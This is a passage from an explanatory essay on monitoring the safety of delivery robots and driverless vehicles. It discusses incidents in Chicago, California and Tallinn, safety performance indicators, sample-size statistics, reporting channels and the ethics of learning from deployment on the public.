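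Both sides could be partly right, since the robot may have waited beside the road and still left before the police came. Andrei Novikov, a member of the transport company's board, said the police would have to establish what happened. No official finding seems to have appeared, and The Machine Record links only to press reports. Moving out of the traffic was probably safer than staying on the crossing, but the robot also needed to remain where injured people and the police could find it.

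### Chicago and California

On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a group of delivery robots clogging the pavement. The operator, Coco, told ABC7 San Francisco that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

The assumption that people can get round a robot in their way failed. It may hold for one robot but not for five. A developer could test each robot thoroughly and never discover the problem, because it arises only when several are together. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, has the same gap because it concentrates on individual systems and does not explicitly cover the extra risks of several working together. A simple remedy would be for the dispatch software to limit how many robots can be on one stretch of pavement.

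On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted.

The assumption that failed here seems to have been about how people close a road. A car can follow cones and signs that match its training and still misinterpret officers who improvise. When officers use patrol cars to hold back traffic, they are signalling to everyone behind them not to pass, but a driverless car that treats the patrol cars as slow vehicles may overtake them. Human drivers understand the signal because they recognise the police and can guess what they want.

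Starship responded by avoiding one junction, while Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, well beyond the area covered by California's order. Avoiding a junction is enough only if the cause is found nowhere else. Illuminated advertisements stand behind traffic lights in many places, so until it had fixed the fault, Starship would also need to check its other crossings or have its robots cross at night only with confirmation from a remote worker.

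In general, an operator that finds a false assumption should first restrict the system wherever the safety case relies on that assumption. It can then work out whether the cause was the location, a change in people's behaviour, a software fault or a bad measurement. It should lift the restriction when it has evidence for a corrected safety argument. A few weeks without incident under the restriction are not such evidence, because the system has not operated in the conditions where the assumption failed.

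### Two indicators for a pavement robot

These operators should be able to find out that an assumption is wrong without waiting for an accident or a video. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the operator has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. "Collisions per thousand deliveries" becomes an indicator only when someone specifies which claim it tests and what value would count against that claim.

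A pavement robot might have these two, with invented figures:

| | Stepping out | Getting past |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | People step out too close for the robot to stop in at most 2 of every 1,000 encounters | When the robot waits, people can pass it without stepping into the road |
| Measurement | Late step-outs per 5,000 encounters in each district | Stops during which someone steps into the road to get past |
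| Threshold | 18 | 1 in 1,000 stops, or any wheelchair user whom the robot blocks |
| Action | Halve the speed limit in that district the same day, and review the recordings before raising it | Remove the waiting place from the map the same day, and send someone to measure the pavement |

The threshold of 18 is a compromise between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the assumption is true and late step-outs are independent, 5,000 encounters will produce up to 10 late step-outs on average, but the number will vary by chance. With a true average of 10, it will reach 18 about 1.4% of the time, or roughly once every 70 weeks in a district with 5,000 encounters a week. If the rate doubles, the average is 20, and the alarm has a 70% chance of going off in the first week and about a 91% chance within two. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner, but staff who get a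 false alarm every month may start to ignore the alarms.

The measurement must not depend entirely on the robot's own detection. If its sensors miss small children, the robot will neither stop for them nor count them, so the indicator will leave out the most dangerous encounters. Someone needs to compare a sample of the counts with the original video or, preferably, with recordings from a camera beside the pavement.

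### How many clean encounters are enough

Late step-outs are common enough to count every week, but injuries should be much rarer. Suppose the safety case claims that fewer than one encounter in 100,000 injures somebody. The rule of three applies here too. It comes from the chance of seeing no injuries in n independent encounters, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound:

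(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 encounters without an injury. A single robot with 200 encounters a day would take more than four years to collect them, whereas a fleet of 1,000 such robots would take a day and a half.

The requirement rises to about 474,000 encounters if one injury occurs and to about 630,000 if two occur. An operator who fixes something after an injury can legitimately restart the count from zero only if the fix removed the cause. Otherwise, an operator who restarts often enough will eventually get a clean run by luck.

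The calculation also relies on independence, and encounters with the public are rarely independent. Suppose the 300,000 encounters involve 3,000 local people who each meet the robots 100 times. Someone who walks carefully round a robot on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday as well, so the second encounter adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this with the formula

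effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of encounters per person and r is the correlation between two encounters with the same person. With m at 100 and r at just 0.1, the 300,000 encounters are worth about 27,500 independent ones. The upper bound is then roughly one in 9,000, which is 11 times weaker than the claim.

Moving to new locations causes a similar problem. If robots have worked in 20 neighbourhoods chosen at random and none of those neighbourhoods was dangerous, up to 14% of comparable neighbourhoods could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence (since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). The millions of encounters inside those 20 neighbourhoods don't reduce that figure. If the company started with the easiest neighbourhoods, as companies sensibly do, the sample isn't random and even 14% is too low.

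Adaptation is harder to correct for. As people learn how a robot behaves, they act differently around it, so old encounters no longer show how the public behaves now. The formula for effective sample size doesn't correct for this. The operator could count only encounters from the last three months, separately for each kind of place. This keeps the evidence relevant but limits how low an injury rate the operator can demonstrate. A fleet with 50,000 recent encounters near schools can't show an injury rate there below about one in 17,000, however long it has been in service.

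### Who notices, and how late

Operators have several ways to learn about failures that their indicators miss.

| Source | What it detects best | What it tends to miss | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | A robot that is stuck and calls for help | A robot that misreads the situation and doesn't call | Seconds to minutes |
| On-site attendants | Near misses and people's reactions | What people do when no attendant is there | None, or a few seconds |
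| Gradual roll-out | Frequent failures, before many people face them | Rare failures and slow adaptation | Weeks to months |
| Public reporting line | Blocked pavements, frights and near misses | Problems that people can't report or don't think worth reporting | Minutes to days |
| Shared incident data | Failures that other operators have already had | Anything that nobody published | Days to months |

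Remote staff probably could not have prevented the collision in Tallinn unless Starship required their approval for every crossing. A robot that wrongly classifies a red light as green detects no problem that would make it call for help. Remote staff are more useful when a robot is stuck, provided the staff aren't too busy. Suppose each robot calls once every two hours on average and each call takes three minutes. One worker with 20 robots is busy half the time, and by a standard queueing formula a robot waits three minutes on average. With 30 robots, the average wait is nine minutes. The formula assumes calls arrive at random, so it does not cover a morning like the one in Chicago, when several robots got into difficulty together.

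Remote workers also make mistakes. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* describes a crash in Tallinn involving a taxi that an operator was driving from about 15 km away. Police said that the operator stopped at a red light and then drove on through the junction, where other traffic hid the taxi from the driver of a vehicle in the bus lane. Nobody was injured. Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver and holds them fully responsible, so it could be convenient to blame the operator for a crash caused by a poor camera view or a badly designed control desk.

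An attendant beside the machine sees more and can act at once. Each of the Tallinn buses in 2017 carried an attendant who explained the technology to passengers and could stop the vehicle with a button. But people may behave better when staff are watching, so a trial with attendants is weak evidence for a service without them. This problem arises whenever an operator removes its staff in stages. The City of Tampere's *Driverless robot bus* (2026) announced that robot buses on a Finnish feeder line, which had already run in real traffic, would operate without a safety driver from 24 June 2026, with remote monitoring. An operator taking that step should treat the first weeks as a new trial, because there are no longer staff on board to calm a passenger or notice that one is about to fall.

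The main benefit of a gradual roll-out is that fewer people encounter a fault before the operator finds it. Suppose a fault injures one person in 100,000 encounters and the operator needs two weeks to notice it. Ten robots with 200 encounters a day each will have 28,000 encounters in that time and probably injure nobody. A thousand robots will have 2.8 million and injure about 28 people. The drawback is that ten robots take five months to reach 300,000 encounters, so a small trial can rule out common injuries before the fleet grows but can't show that rare ones are rare enough.

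Members of the public notice things that company records leave out. In 2017 the authorities in Tallinn reported no major incidents in the buses' first three days, while onlookers described near misses. Both accounts were accurate, because the authorities were counting collisions. A reporting line would collect such observations if people could find it. A telephone number printed on a robot doesn't help a blind pedestrian, or a bus passenger who never saw the robot. The bus company, the police and groups representing disabled people should therefore each have a direct line to the robot operator.

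Shared data let one operator learn from another's accidents, though the existing collections depend heavily on the press. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) is an entry in an international incident monitor, with an AI-generated summary. It describes delivery robots that shattered the glass of bus shelters in cities including Chicago and Valence, without reported injuries. An operator elsewhere could add glass shelters to its hazard list, but could not estimate how often such crashes happen, because the entry does not give the number of robots or trips. In April 2020 a delivery robot in Tallinn struck the wheel of a turning bus and, according to Daily Baltic, nobody was injured. The cause may have been quite different, but the collision was a good reason to ask what happens to a bus's passengers when a robot hits it.

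Regulators could make such data more useful by requiring operators to report near misses and hard braking, along with the number of encounters. Operators may resist, because the one that reports most carefully will look the most dangerous.

### Learning from people who never agreed to it

Someone could object that an operator that learns while its system is in service is experimenting on the public. It exposes passers-by, without their consent, to a risk it has not fully measured, partly to measure that risk. Medical researchers who tested a drug this way would face serious consequences.

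The usual reply is that putting the robot on the street is what exposes people to danger, and that counting what happens adds little to it, apart from the loss of privacy if the robot records people. An operator that did not count would expose people to the same danger for longer. A city also could not get consent from every pedestrian, and nobody expects it to before it opens a new tram line.

This is a good defence of monitoring, but it does not justify the deployment. Hawkins and colleagues note that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it, and ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. An operator could also ask whether it would still run the robot if it knew the assumption was false. Suppose the robot is so light and slow that twice as many late step-outs would mean a few more bruises. Counting them then checks an argument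 that was already adequate. But if children will break bones unless the assumption is true, the operator is using them to test it. The operator should first run the robot more slowly, with an attendant, or in a closed area with families who have agreed to take part.

Deliberately varying the risk needs a stronger justification than monitoring does. A company that ran fast robots past one school and slow ones past another, to see how many more children the fast ones hit, would be experimenting on those children. An independent ethics committee should have to approve the experiment beforehand, and would have good reason to refuse.
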